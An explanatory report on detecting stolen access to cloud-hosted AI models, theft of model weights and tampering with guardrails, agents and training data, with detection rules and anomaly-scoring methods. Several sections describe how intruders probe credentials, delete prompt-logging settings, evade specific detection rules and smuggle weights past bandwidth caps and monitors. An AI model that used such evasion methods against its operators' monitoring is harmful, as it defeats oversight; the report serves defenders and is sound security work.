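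Azure's model service doesn't record inputs and outputs even with resource logs on, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*. To record them, a company has to send its requests through a gateway, Azure API Management. The blog post *Generative AI in Azure for the Generalist*, from Journey of the Geek, explains that an administrator has to enable the log twice, once for the gateway and again for the particular models behind it. An attacker who can reach the model service directly will bypass the gateway and its logging, so the company also has to block direct access.

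Google divides its audit log into Admin Activity, which customers can't turn off, and Data Access, which includes queries to hosted models and is off by default for most services. Google keeps Admin Activity entries for 400 days, much longer than the free histories at AWS and Microsoft, but these entries don't include model queries, so the extra time is of little use against someone who only queries a model. Of the three providers, only AWS records who made each model call by default, and only at its older endpoint, which it is now supplementing with a newer one.

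### Activity outside the provider's logs

A company can turn on every log described above and still miss some intrusions, because the request never passes through the provider's permission system.

Some companies download a model and run it on a rented machine with server software such as Ollama, which doesn't require authentication by default. If the machine is open to the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model without a credential, so there is no sign-in to record. The cloud's audit log records the creation of the machine and perhaps the firewall change that exposed it, but not the queries. To detect outside use, the company would have to check the server's own log, if it keeps one, or look in network flow records for connections from unfamiliar addresses.

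How often intruders get in through identity problems depends on which incidents are counted. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) reports that they did so in 83 percent of the cloud and online-software incidents that Google's Mandiant investigators handled in the second half of 2025. In a separate set of incidents on Google Cloud, intruders exploited vulnerable software in 44.5 percent of cases and weak or missing credentials in 27.2 percent. Google notes that this set doesn't represent all its customers. Neither set is specific to AI, but the second is more relevant to a company that runs its own model servers than to one that only rents access to a model.

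An intruder who enters through a server may still appear in the audit log later. If the server has a role and the intruder uses it to read files or call other services, the provider records those requests in the usual way. An intruder who only wants free use of the model doesn't need to make such requests.

If the document-search program used a key bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of going through Bedrock, its questions would go straight to that company and wouldn't appear in the AWS audit log. If a thief copied the key and used it elsewhere, the main evidence would be in the AI company's usage records and invoice, so the victim would depend on how much detail that company provides. AWS might have a record of someone fetching the key from its secret store, but not if the thief found the key in a code repository or on a developer's laptop.

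Finally, a company may have cloud accounts that its security team doesn't know about. A developer might have opened one for an experiment with a company card, or an acquired business might have brought several with it. CloudTrail keeps a 90-day history in each account, but nobody is looking at it. An organisation-wide trail doesn't help, because it collects events only from accounts that an administrator has added to the organisation. The finance department may learn about these accounts before the security team does, because it has to pay for them.

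## Detecting stolen access to hosted models

A thief who wants free use of a hosted model usually starts with a few small requests to check whether the stolen credential works, which models the account can use, and whether the account stores prompts. On AWS, CloudTrail records most of these requests by default, so a defender may be able to stop the thief before the expensive calls begin.

### The first documented case

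Sysdig published the first account of LLMjacking in May 2024 and coined the term. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an intruder who used a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, to break into a server and copy cloud credentials from it. The intruder had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and OpenAI.

The script tested access without asking the models any real questions. On Bedrock, it sent Claude a request with the maximum answer length set to an impossible value, minus one token. If the credential had lacked access to the model, Bedrock would have returned `AccessDenied`. Instead it returned `ValidationException`, which meant that the credential had access, the model was switched on, and only the request was faulty. The intruder learned from this that the key was worth keeping. Claude never produced an answer, so the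 test should not have added to the bill.

CloudTrail recorded the error code and a message giving the permitted range, 1 to 1,000,000 tokens. Defenders can search for the same code. A single error may be a programmer's mistake, but a working program is unlikely to request an answer of -1 tokens, and even less likely to do so in one region after another, as this intruder did.

The script also checked whether the account stored prompts. It referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people send requests to models through a shared pool of credentials without seeing them. Brucato took this as a sign that the intruder meant to sell access. By default, the proxy refuses to use an AWS key if prompt logging is on. Turning on prompt logging may therefore drive some thieves away, though others don't check.

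### What each stage leaves in the log

Later intruders have added steps to this sequence. The table lists the CloudTrail event names for each stage and an innocent reason the same events might appear.

| Stage | Events on AWS | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the available models | `ListFoundationModels`, `GetFoundationModelAvailability` | A developer is choosing a model |
| Probing for access | `InvokeModel` with an error | A program has a wrong setting |
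| Reading or removing the prompt-logging settings | `GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` | An administrator is reviewing settings or cutting storage costs |
| Switching on more models | `PutUseCaseForModelAccess`, `CreateFoundationModelAgreement`, `PutFoundationModelEntitlement` | The company is adopting a new model |
| Raising usage limits | `RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` | An application has more users |
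| Calling models in volume | `InvokeModel`, `InvokeModelWithResponseStream`, `Converse`, `ConverseStream` | The application is busy |

The resale itself happens on the thief's own server, so CloudTrail has no entry for it, only for the calls that the server forwards.

In the first case, the intruder looked for models that the victim had already enabled. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that by September 2024 intruders were enabling models themselves and deleting the prompt-logging settings that earlier intruders had only read. Some models require customers to submit a form with the company's name, its website and a reason for wanting access. Intruders fill in the form themselves or reuse one the victim had already submitted.

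They can also subscribe to models through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for third-party software. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces a case from FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet. Someone with a leaked administrator key created a new user, subscribed to models through Marketplace and began calling them. The subscription events come from Marketplace, so an investigator who searches only for Bedrock events won't find them.

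### Six weeks with a leaked key

The best public evidence on timing comes from an experiment by Permiso, an identity security company. Several of its clients had suffered LLMjacking, nearly always after someone exposed a key on GitHub, but none had stored the prompts. So in June 2024, according to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, its researchers turned on prompt logging in a decoy account and put one of the account's keys on GitHub.

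Intruders tried the key on Bedrock within minutes. AWS noticed the exposed key the same day and emailed Permiso, which left the key active. Over the next six weeks, intruders from twelve networks used nine Bedrock operations. On 1 August, AWS applied a quarantine policy to the key, but the policy didn't block Bedrock calls. On 5 August, one intruder's calls rose into the thousands. AWS cut off the account's access to Bedrock about 35 hours later, 42 days after the first misuse. AWS has since added Bedrock to the quarantine policy, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

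Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about cybercrime, reports that the key was serving a sex-chat service within minutes. By Permiso's dates, only the tests came that quickly, and the heavy use began almost six weeks later. A defender who watched for the tests would have had far longer to react than one who waited for the heavy use. Spotting the tests would be harder in a working account, though, because nobody had a legitimate reason to use the decoy key, so every log entry was hostile.

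Over two days, the intruder made more than 75,000 successful calls. Almost all were for sexual role-play, and a small share involved the sexual exploitation of children. Nearly all the calls came from a single IP address in Moldova. Stolen access is easier to notice when a reseller sends its customers' requests through one server, because the victim's log shows one very busy new address instead of thousands of unfamiliar ones.

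### A market in stolen access

Sysdig counted more than 85,000 Bedrock requests by intruders over several months of 2024, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July. About 95 percent of the prompts it analysed were role-play. One user was a student at a Russian university who was working on a chatbot project and could not buy access legally because of sanctions. Such customers want ordinary answers from a model that is unavailable to them or too expensive.

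Some resellers sell access to a model with its safeguards weakened. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that in late July 2024 Microsoft discovered people generating illicit content with its customers' stolen Azure OpenAI keys, which they had collected from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and obtained a court order to seize a website the operation depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers of the tools. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them, and users, who often made sexual images of celebrities.

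*Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the group's proxy server sent requests designed to look like legitimate Azure requests, so a defender could not have relied on malformed requests to find it. The requests' source address, volume and content would have been better evidence, but by default Azure gives customers no record of individual model requests.

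Other resellers get in through AI servers left open to the internet, without a stolen key. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the AI security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems, an average of 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel (2026) trace the supply chain behind them in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Automated scanners looked for open servers. Two to eight hours after a scan, machines linked to a site called silver.inc tested the servers it had found, sometimes with placeholder keys such as "sk-test". The site then sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60 percent, taking payment through PayPal or in cryptocurrency.

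The targets were mostly servers without authentication, such as Ollama on its usual port, so the provider's audit log would have recorded few of these requests. The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoys, so they don't show how many victims there were. By late January, 60 percent of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Cohen and Fogel showed that a business was reselling access, but their total is weak evidence of how often thieves misuse cloud credentials.

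Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November by its threat intelligence group and its incident-response business Mandiant, covers real victims, including financial, retail, technology and transport companies on three continents (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In several cases the victim had never switched on the AI services that the intruders used. The report cites charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access, as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

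Google says some groups break into companies and steal credentials, while "LLM mixers" pool those credentials and resell access. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one mixer offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) identifies the service as Jet Night. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys, and linked it to an intruder who made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in costs. That is at least 17 calls a second, about three times the rate in the busiest three hours Sysdig recorded in 2024.

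Sysdig based its early cost estimates on assumed usage, not actual bills. Brucato assumed that a thief would use Claude 2 at its full limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. That comes to $8 a minute in each region, or $46,080 a day across four regions. Four months later, Sysdig estimated over $100,000 a day for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Mandiant has handled cases with losses of this size, but they are probably not typical, because a company that loses a few hundred dollars is unlikely to hire Mandiant.

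### Rules for catching the thief

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* is a rule that joins two stages of the theft. It works as follows:

1. It finds a successful `ListFoundationModels` request signed with a long-term key.
2. It looks for a successful model call with the same key, through any of the four operations in the last row of the table.
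3. If the call came within 15 minutes of the listing, it raises an alert of high severity.

The search runs every ten minutes and covers the previous half hour, so it catches pairs of events that fall across two runs. Elastic reasons that production programs almost always use roles and don't need to list the available models. The document-search program would never trigger the rule, but it would be triggered by a developer trying out Bedrock from a laptop with a long-term key. Elastic tells analysts to check who owns the key, whether the address and software fit that person, and whether a burst of calls followed.

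An intruder can avoid the rule without knowing it exists. Permiso often saw intruders skip listing the models and just call one to see whether it worked. The rule also misses intruders who use a role's stolen temporary credentials, and those who list the models with one key and then call them as a newly created user. It covers only Bedrock's older endpoint.

Because the rule requires a successful call, it also ignores failed probes. Brucato's rule for Falco, an open-source detection tool, detects such probes by raising a warning whenever an `InvokeModel` request returns `ValidationException`, whatever kind of credential the caller used. Its false alarms come from mistakes in developers' requests, which may be frequent on a busy team. The rule would miss a thief whose first request is valid or who probes through `Converse`, which has its own event name. Sysdig saw intruders using `Converse`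 within 30 days of its launch and warned that it needs separate detections.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses a different sign in its rule *Amazon Bedrock activity InvokeModel multiple regions*, which raises an alert when one identity tries to call a model in several regions. Usage limits apply to each region separately, so a thief could use several to get more out of a model, as Brucato's cost calculation assumes. A company that spreads its own requests over several regions to get more capacity would also trigger the alert, but requests that Bedrock itself passes to another region should not.

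A thief who stays in one region would escape Datadog's rule, as would one who uses a different stolen key in each region. The rule initially covered long-term access keys. Datadog added temporary credentials in December 2024 and Bedrock's own long-term keys in October 2025, a few months after AWS introduced them. Datadog suggests putting legitimate users who trigger the rule on a suppression list. This reduces false alarms, but anyone who later steals a listed user's key can work in any number of regions without triggering an alert.

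Some AWS operations that switch on models are meant only for the web console, where people sign in and no long-term key signs the request. Permiso's rules therefore treat a long-term key as suspicious if it is used for one of these operations or if the client software identifies itself as a web browser. An administrator's homemade script might trigger these rules, but Permiso says this is rare. An intruder can avoid the rules by creating a console password for a new user and switching on models through the form there.

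Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a November 2024 campaign by an intruder it calls JINX-2401, who had stolen a key with administrator rights from one of Wiz's customers. When calls to Bedrock failed, the intruder created a user with a console password and requested access to models through the console. An organisation-wide policy blocked the requests. The intruder created two more users but still could not get access. Elastic's rule would not have raised an alert at any point, because no call succeeded.

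Wiz has four rules for such activity. Two match names from this campaign: a policy called "New_Policy" that grants Bedrock permissions, and user names made of a capital letter, five lowercase letters and three digits. A company with account names like "Martin204" would get false alarms from the user-name rule, and an intruder can avoid both rules by choosing other names. A third rule, like Brucato's, matches error codes that suggest somebody is checking for access.

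The fourth rule, the most general, raises an alert when an unusual caller makes repeated `InvokeModel` requests within a short time. It doesn't depend on the type of key, the region or a prior listing, so it could catch several of the thieves that the other rules miss. But it needs a baseline to decide which callers are unusual. It can therefore flag a new application on its first day and miss a thief who has taken over the document-search program's role, at least until the thief makes an unusually large number of calls.

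None of these companies publishes a false positive rate for its rules, so a buyer can't tell from the descriptions which would work best. How well a rule works depends heavily on how the buyer uses AI. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, 2025 guidance from a security monitoring company, says that a business with no generative AI can raise an alert on any model call and expect few false alarms. The guidance calls anomaly detection "incredibly difficult in practice" where Bedrock is in regular use.

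FortiGuard is more cautious, recommending action on an account's first use of Bedrock only if there is a second sign, such as a new identity or an unfamiliar address. Red Canary's position is sound for a company that has decided against Bedrock and told its developers so, while FortiGuard's is sound for one where any team may start an experiment. A company that has decided against Bedrock can also block it across the whole organisation, as the policy that stopped JINX-2401 did. Any attempt to use it then fails without incurring charges and leaves an error in the log that somebody should investigate.

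Intruders can also switch identities so often that each one's history is too short to be useful. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on a "burn and rotate" method, in which an intruder repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to get around usage limits. A rule that tracks a single key or user would detect only a fragment of the theft. But the default logs record every creation and deletion, and the pattern stands out because few companies create accounts that call an expensive model and disappear soon afterwards. Google advises customers to prioritise detecting changes to AI accounts and services, and to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security event.

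### Spending alerts

A spending alert tells the customer when charges have passed, or will soon pass, a sum the customer has chosen. It works regardless of what kind of credential the thief used, which operation they called or how many regions they used. It also covers calls to Bedrock's newer endpoint, which CloudTrail doesn't log by default. For a thief who wants volume, this is the hardest alarm to avoid, because using the model costs money.

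Losses grow while detection is delayed. At $100,000 a day, a theft costs about $4,200 an hour. CloudTrail usually delivers an event within five minutes and Elastic's rule runs every ten minutes, so an alert could arrive about 15 minutes after the first successful call, when the theft has cost roughly $1,000. If somebody instead finds the charges the next morning, twelve hours into the theft, the cost would be $50,000. Even the alert may come too late to prevent other damage. Techzine reports that an intruder in November 2025 gained full administrator rights in an AWS account in less than ten minutes.

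In Permiso's experiment, the company's rule about console-only operations could have raised an alarm during the earlier tests, weeks before a spending alert, because there was little spending until 5 August.

Thefts that are small compared with the victim's normal bill may never set off a spending alert. Suppose the document-search program costs $2,000 a day and the company sets its alert at $3,000. A thief who adds $500 a day stays below the threshold and costs the company $15,000 a month. A lower threshold would catch the thief, but it would also set off alerts for a busy week, a switch to a more expensive model, or a faulty program that repeats its requests. The thief may also know how much has been spent. The intruder who rotated service accounts was watching the victim's billing page and could have slowed down if the charges were growing too fast.

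Usage alarms fall between the two methods. Brucato notes that AWS customers can set them on Bedrock's metrics. These alarms can react to a surge without waiting for the billing system, but choosing a threshold is still a problem. An analyst also still has to find the responsible key in CloudTrail before anyone can disable it.

Spending alerts work only if somebody has set them up and the right people receive them. Allan Juma of the security company ESET, whom Tredger interviewed, says security and finance teams should both review billing data. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, an article for Sysdig, gives the same advice. A finance department may attribute a sudden rise in spending to a successful product launch and not ask about it until the end of the month.

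Unlike an alert, a spending cap stops the service when charges reach the limit. This protects the company's money, but it also stops the document-search program, so a thief can shut the program down by using up the allowance. Brucato points out that thieves can already do this by exhausting a model's usage limit. Google recommends limits on individual models and keys as well as overall caps. If the document-search program has its own allowance, it can keep running even after a thief with a developer's stolen key uses up the developer's allowance.

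## Detecting theft or tampering of models, data and guardrails

A spending alert won't catch someone who copies a model instead of using it. Sending a terabyte out of AWS costs less than $100 at standard prices, a charge that would go unnoticed in most companies' bills. The loss is also permanent. A company can revoke a stolen key, but a thief who has a model's weights can keep running the model elsewhere, outside the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

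### Following a stolen file

The document-search program rents its model from Amazon, so the company has no weights to lose. Suppose it now trains a model of its own and keeps one terabyte of weights in S3, Amazon's file storage service, encrypted with a key that the company manages. A thief could take the file straight from storage or copy the disk of a machine that runs the model. The possible steps leave these records:

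| Step | Record on AWS | When the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file from storage | `GetObject`, with the number of bytes sent | Data events are off |
| Decrypting the file | `Decrypt`, from Amazon's key service | The company uses S3's standard encryption |
| Copying a machine's disk | `CreateSnapshot` | The thief copies files from inside the machine |
| Sharing the disk copy with another account | `ModifySnapshotAttribute`, then `SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated` if that account copies it | The thief copies the files out without sharing the disk copy |
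| Sending the file over the internet | Network flow records | Flow records are off, or the thief downloads straight from S3 |

CloudTrail treats decryption as a management event, so the decryption record can reveal access to the weights even if the company never paid to record file reads. KodeKloud, a training company, recommends customer-managed keys partly because they let a company audit access to its AI files. However, some companies leave encryption-key events out of their trails because there are so many of them. A cost-saving setting in S3 also reduces the number of decryption requests, so one entry may cover many reads and name only the storage location.

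Reading the weights is also normal, because every machine that serves the model loads the whole file when it starts, under the same role each time. An analyst can look for a read by a different identity or from an unfamiliar address. A thief who has taken over a serving machine would produce neither sign, but might still cause a mismatch between reads and startups, such as 21 full reads on a day when only 20 machines started.

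Sharing a disk copy, or *snapshot*, is easier to judge. Backup software makes snapshots every night, but few companies have a reason to share one with an unknown AWS account. A rule that alerts whenever someone shares a snapshot outside the company should therefore produce few false alarms. If the disk is encrypted, the thief must also let the other account use the encryption key, which leaves a second record.

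### Limits on outbound traffic

Capping outbound traffic gives defenders more time to stop a theft if someone is monitoring for it. A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If an alert reaches an analyst 15 minutes after the transfer begins, the thief has already finished on the faster connection. On the slower one, the thief has about 11 gigabytes, roughly 1 percent of the file, and the analyst has most of a day to cut the connection.

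*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can shorten that time by compressing the weights. A thief who shrank the file to a tenth of its size would need just over two hours at 100 megabits per second. The paper recommends limiting uploads to the minimum that legitimate users need. That limit can be quite low for a model that only writes text. A server that sends 1,000 answers a second, each about 700 words long, uses around 32 megabits per second. At that rate, a terabyte takes almost three days to upload. A service that produces video would need a much higher limit.

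The paper also argues that anomaly monitoring is more likely to work here than elsewhere, because servers that run models do narrow and predictable work. Daszczyszak and colleagues object that normal behaviour on a company network varies too much to define, but that largely doesn't apply to these servers. A patient thief can still stay well below any cap. At 1 megabit per second, the full terabyte would take 93 days to transfer, and the extra traffic would be hard to see on a busy server. The company therefore needs a running total of data sent for each machine and destination, as well as a limit on speed.

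*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests also letting a message leave the server only if it answers an incoming request. Malicious software on the server then can't start a transfer itself, but it could still hide pieces of the weights in answers to an accomplice. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found in simulations that a monitor usually caught a simple version of this trick within fifteen answers, but that a better-informed attacker could evade it on some models.

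These limits don't apply to a copy that stays inside the cloud. If a thief shares a snapshot with another AWS account, the data moves over Amazon's network and never reaches the company's outbound connection. A download from S3 with a stolen credential also bypasses that connection. For the cap to work, the company also has to refuse reads from outside its network and restrict which accounts can receive copies.

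### What AI companies do

Much of the public discussion stems from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It describes 38 ways of attacking model weights, in nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One category is compromising existing credentials. Another is running unauthorised code, which may not involve the cloud provider's permission system at all.

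The RAND report also defines five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can fend off only amateurs. Level 3 is meant to defend against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a government has made a priority target.

Anthropic adopted outbound limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. The company didn't publish the limits, but it expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights unnoticed. It reported that imposing any limit was useful because staff had to work out where data was leaving its systems.

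An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. These controls help with detection as well as prevention, because an analyst can compare each use of the weights with the list of approvals. Any use without an approval calls for an immediate investigation.

As of August 2026, Anthropic listed ten controls for protecting model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document. They include bandwidth limits, two-person approval, restrictions on where cloud storage can be, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud identities, and a policy that rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. That policy would stop a thief who copied an administrator's credential to a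 laptop. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how complete any of the ten is.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends similar logging and detection of exfiltration. It also recommends searching for weights stored in the wrong place, because a researcher's forgotten copy in a test account may have no cap, approval system or file-read logging.

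Anthropic says its protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers who use previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer can yet stop them. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating, but it does not contradict Anthropic's own admission about government hackers.

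Very few cases of weight theft are public, so there is almost nothing to test these defences against. The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, began after Meta started giving the weights to approved researchers, and a detector would find little suspicious in a permitted download. Other security failures at AI companies exposed things other than weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, contractors who worked for Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that let them query an unreleased model, but Anthropic says they didn't reach any weights. The shortage of cases is weak evidence that the defences work, since a company that failed to notice a theft would have nothing to report.

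### Changes to agents, guardrails and knowledge bases

An intruder who can't steal a model, or doesn't want to, may be able to change what it does for the company. In March 2026 XM Cyber, which maps possible attack routes, described eight routes through Amazon Bedrock, each starting from a permission the intruder already holds. Its researcher Eli Shparaga summarised them in The Hacker News (2026), and XM Cyber's *Building and Scaling Secure Agentic AI Applications in AWS Bedrock* gives a longer account. The routes involve *flows*, which are fixed sequences of steps for a model to follow; *managed prompts*, which are templates that several applications can share; and Lambda, the Amazon service that runs the small programs agents use as tools.

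The table groups the eight routes by the events a defender would see.

| What happens | Main events | XM Cyber's routes |
|---|---|---|
| An application gets new instructions or steps | `UpdateAgent`, `CreateAgentActionGroup`, `UpdateFlow`, `UpdatePrompt` | Direct changes to agents; flows; managed prompts |
| Someone changes or removes a filter | `UpdateGuardrail`, `DeleteGuardrail` | Guardrails |
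| An agent's tool gets new code | Lambda code updates and new code libraries | Indirect changes to agents |
| Prompt logs go somewhere else or disappear | `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`, `DeleteLogStream` | Invocation logs |
| Someone reads data or passwords without changing anything | `GetKnowledgeBase`, `GetSecretValue`, file reads | A knowledge base's sources; its database |

Most of these changes are management events, so CloudTrail records them by default. But developers make the same changes when they improve an application. An `UpdateGuardrail` event shows who changed the guardrail and when, but the person may have made it stricter. To find out, an analyst has to compare the new settings with a saved copy of the old ones.

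Bedrock also keeps a working draft of each guardrail and prompt alongside numbered versions. An update changes only the draft, so an application that uses a numbered version is unaffected until someone publishes a new version and switches the application to it. The publication and the switch are separate events, and they are a better guide than the update to whether the change has affected users.

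Users may not notice a malicious change. Shparaga describes how an extra step in a flow can send the intruder a copy of the data while the application works normally. A new prompt template takes effect without a new application release, so tools that track software releases miss it. An intruder can also redirect the prompt log to their own storage. Logging stays on, so an alert that only detects disabled logging would miss the change. A rule that checks whether the log's destination belongs to the company would catch it.

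The knowledge-base routes are harder to detect because the intruder changes nothing. Fetching a stored password leaves a `GetSecretValue` event, but the document-search program may produce that event every day. If the password opens an outside database, such as the vector database Pinecone, AWS has no record of the intruder's later queries to it. Shparaga adds that a stolen SharePoint credential might let an intruder move from Bedrock into the company's main directory of user accounts.

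XM Cyber tested these routes but doesn't report that attackers have used them. The logging route is the closest match to real intrusions, since attackers who stole model access have deleted prompt-logging settings. The starting permissions are more powerful than the article's term "low-level" suggests. A program that only answers questions doesn't need permission to rewrite agents or delete guardrails, and an intruder who can do either already has substantial access.

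A company can use one role to run an application and another to deploy it. If only the deployment role may make the changes in the table, an attempt by any other identity deserves an alert, even if AWS denies it. Many companies may not have this separation. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research arm, found that an AWS toolkit for launching agents creates roles with broad privileges across the whole account by default.

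### Altered training data

A rule that flags unusual identities does little to detect tampering by an identity whose job is to change files. Suppose a company's data pipeline rewrites 5,000 training files every night, and an intruder who controls the pipeline's role replaces one of them during the run. If the company records data events, CloudTrail has 5,000 write entries with the same role, storage location and hour, and the entry for the intruder's write looks like the rest. It gives the file's name and the amount of data but not the contents. *AI in the Crosshairs*, an article by Verma and Bharti for the security company Trend Micro, demonstrates how configuration mistakes in Bedrock and in SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models, can open a pipeline to such tampering.

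A *hash*, a short string computed from a file's contents, can show that the file has changed, because changing even one letter produces a different hash. The company records the hash when it approves a file and computes it again just before training. A mismatch means that the file is no longer the approved one, but not necessarily that an attacker changed it, because the pipeline's legitimate edits also produce new hashes. If the pipeline's role can edit the list of approved hashes, an intruder using that role can add the altered file's hash, so a different identity should control the list.

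A record of origin, or *provenance* record, helps explain a new hash. It lists the job that produced the file, the inputs and the version of the code, and the build system signs it so that others can detect a forgery. Anthropic uses SLSA, a public framework for such records, to protect its software build process. In the example, 4,999 files would have a record from that night's job, and the intruder's replacement would have none unless the intruder could also get the build system to sign one.

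The method works less well if the intruder alters the pipeline's code or a trusted input, because every file then still has a valid signature and an accurate record of how the pipeline made it. But once someone discovers the alteration, the company can use these records to find every affected file and determine which data to discard and which models to retrain.

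## How a detector learns what is normal for an identity

A detector has to build a profile of an identity's normal behaviour from past log entries, and allow for some variation, because there is no approved version to compare against as there is for a file's hash. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning described this method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user and reporting departures from it, reasoning that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally.

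Detectors for cloud logs follow the same cycle:

1. The detector takes certain fields from each log entry, such as the identity, the action, the network and the client software.
2. It computes a score for how unusual the entry is, given the identity's history.
3. If the score passes a threshold, it raises an alert.
4. It adds the entry to the history, so the baseline follows changes in the identity's work.

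The methods differ mostly in how they compute the score.

### First-seen rules

A first-seen rule raises an alert when an identity does something that isn't in its history. The document-search program always calls the same model, from the same cluster, through the same version of Amazon's Python library. If a thief uses its credentials from a laptop, the network will be new, and the client software's description probably will be too.

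The rule's results depend on how far back the history goes. Microsoft Sentinel, a service for collecting and analysing logs, compares a user's actions with the previous 180 days, but the countries a user connects from with only the previous 90, according to Microsoft. A job that runs once a year therefore counts as a first-time action every year, and an administrator who visits the Singapore office every four months sets off the country check on each trip. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a rule that deliberately covers infrequent actions. It flags administrative actions on AI services that an identity has never performed before or has not performed "in a while".

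Analysts can understand first-seen alerts immediately. But the history records only whether each item has been seen before, so a role that listed the available models once in March can list them a thousand times in April without triggering the rule. Little published evidence shows how much first-seen rules add. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) compared benign and suspicious behaviour under identical permissions, but had to drop the first-time-action measure because it never varied in the test data.

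### Counts and moving averages

Suppose the document-search program makes 1,600 model calls on an average day, with a standard deviation of 200. (The standard deviation measures how widely the daily counts spread around their average.) The score for a new day is:

score = (today's count − average) ÷ standard deviation

A thief who adds 500 calls to an average day produces a score of 2.5, and one who adds 1,000 produces a score of 5. With a threshold of 3, only the larger theft raises an alert.

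If the counts followed a bell curve, about 1 in 740 harmless counts would exceed that threshold. A company that checks 500 identities every hour makes 12,000 checks a day and would get about 16 false alarms. Real activity tends to come in bursts, so there would probably be more.

A moving average keeps the baseline up to date. One common form gives the newest day a weight of a tenth:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × today's count

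If the thief adds 1,000 calls every day, the average rises to 1,700 after one day and to about 2,120 after a week, when half of the stolen calls count as normal. The company could leave flagged days out of the average, but then a legitimate rise in use would set off an alert every day until somebody reset the baseline.

Weekly patterns cause a different error. Suppose the program makes 2,200 calls on each weekday and 100 on each day of the weekend. The average is again 1,600, but the standard deviation is now about 950, and a count has to reach roughly 4,450 before the detector raises an alert. A thief could double the traffic on a Tuesday, or make twenty times the usual number of calls on a Sunday, without triggering one. With separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, the detector would catch both.

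GuardDuty counts reads of stored files. AWS's *Finding details* lists three counts that cover the past 24 hours: an identity's reads from one storage location, its reads from all locations, and everyone's reads from the affected location. Because these are counts of requests, a thief's software might fetch a terabyte of weights in one request without raising them much, though thousands of smaller requests would. The number of bytes in each log entry would be a better measure for large files.

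### Rarity scores

A rarity score measures how improbable an event is for a particular identity. Suppose the document-search program's role made 60,000 calls in 30 days, of which 48,000 were model calls, and never listed the available models. The detector recognises 200 types of event. It scores a new event as follows:

1. It adds one to the count for each of the 200 types, which brings the total to 60,200. Without this step, an event the role had never produced would have a probability of zero and an infinite score.
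2. It divides the event's count by the total. A listing call has a probability of 1/60,200, and a model call has a probability of 48,001/60,200, or about 0.8.
3. It takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. The listing call scores 15.9 bits and the model call scores 0.3.

Each extra bit halves the probability, so 15.9 bits is about as unlikely as 16 heads in a row.

With a threshold of 12 bits, the detector alerts on any type of event that the role produced 13 times or fewer in the month. If it adds each new event to the history, a thief who keeps listing models will trigger 14 alerts, and the fifteenth listing will fall just below the threshold.

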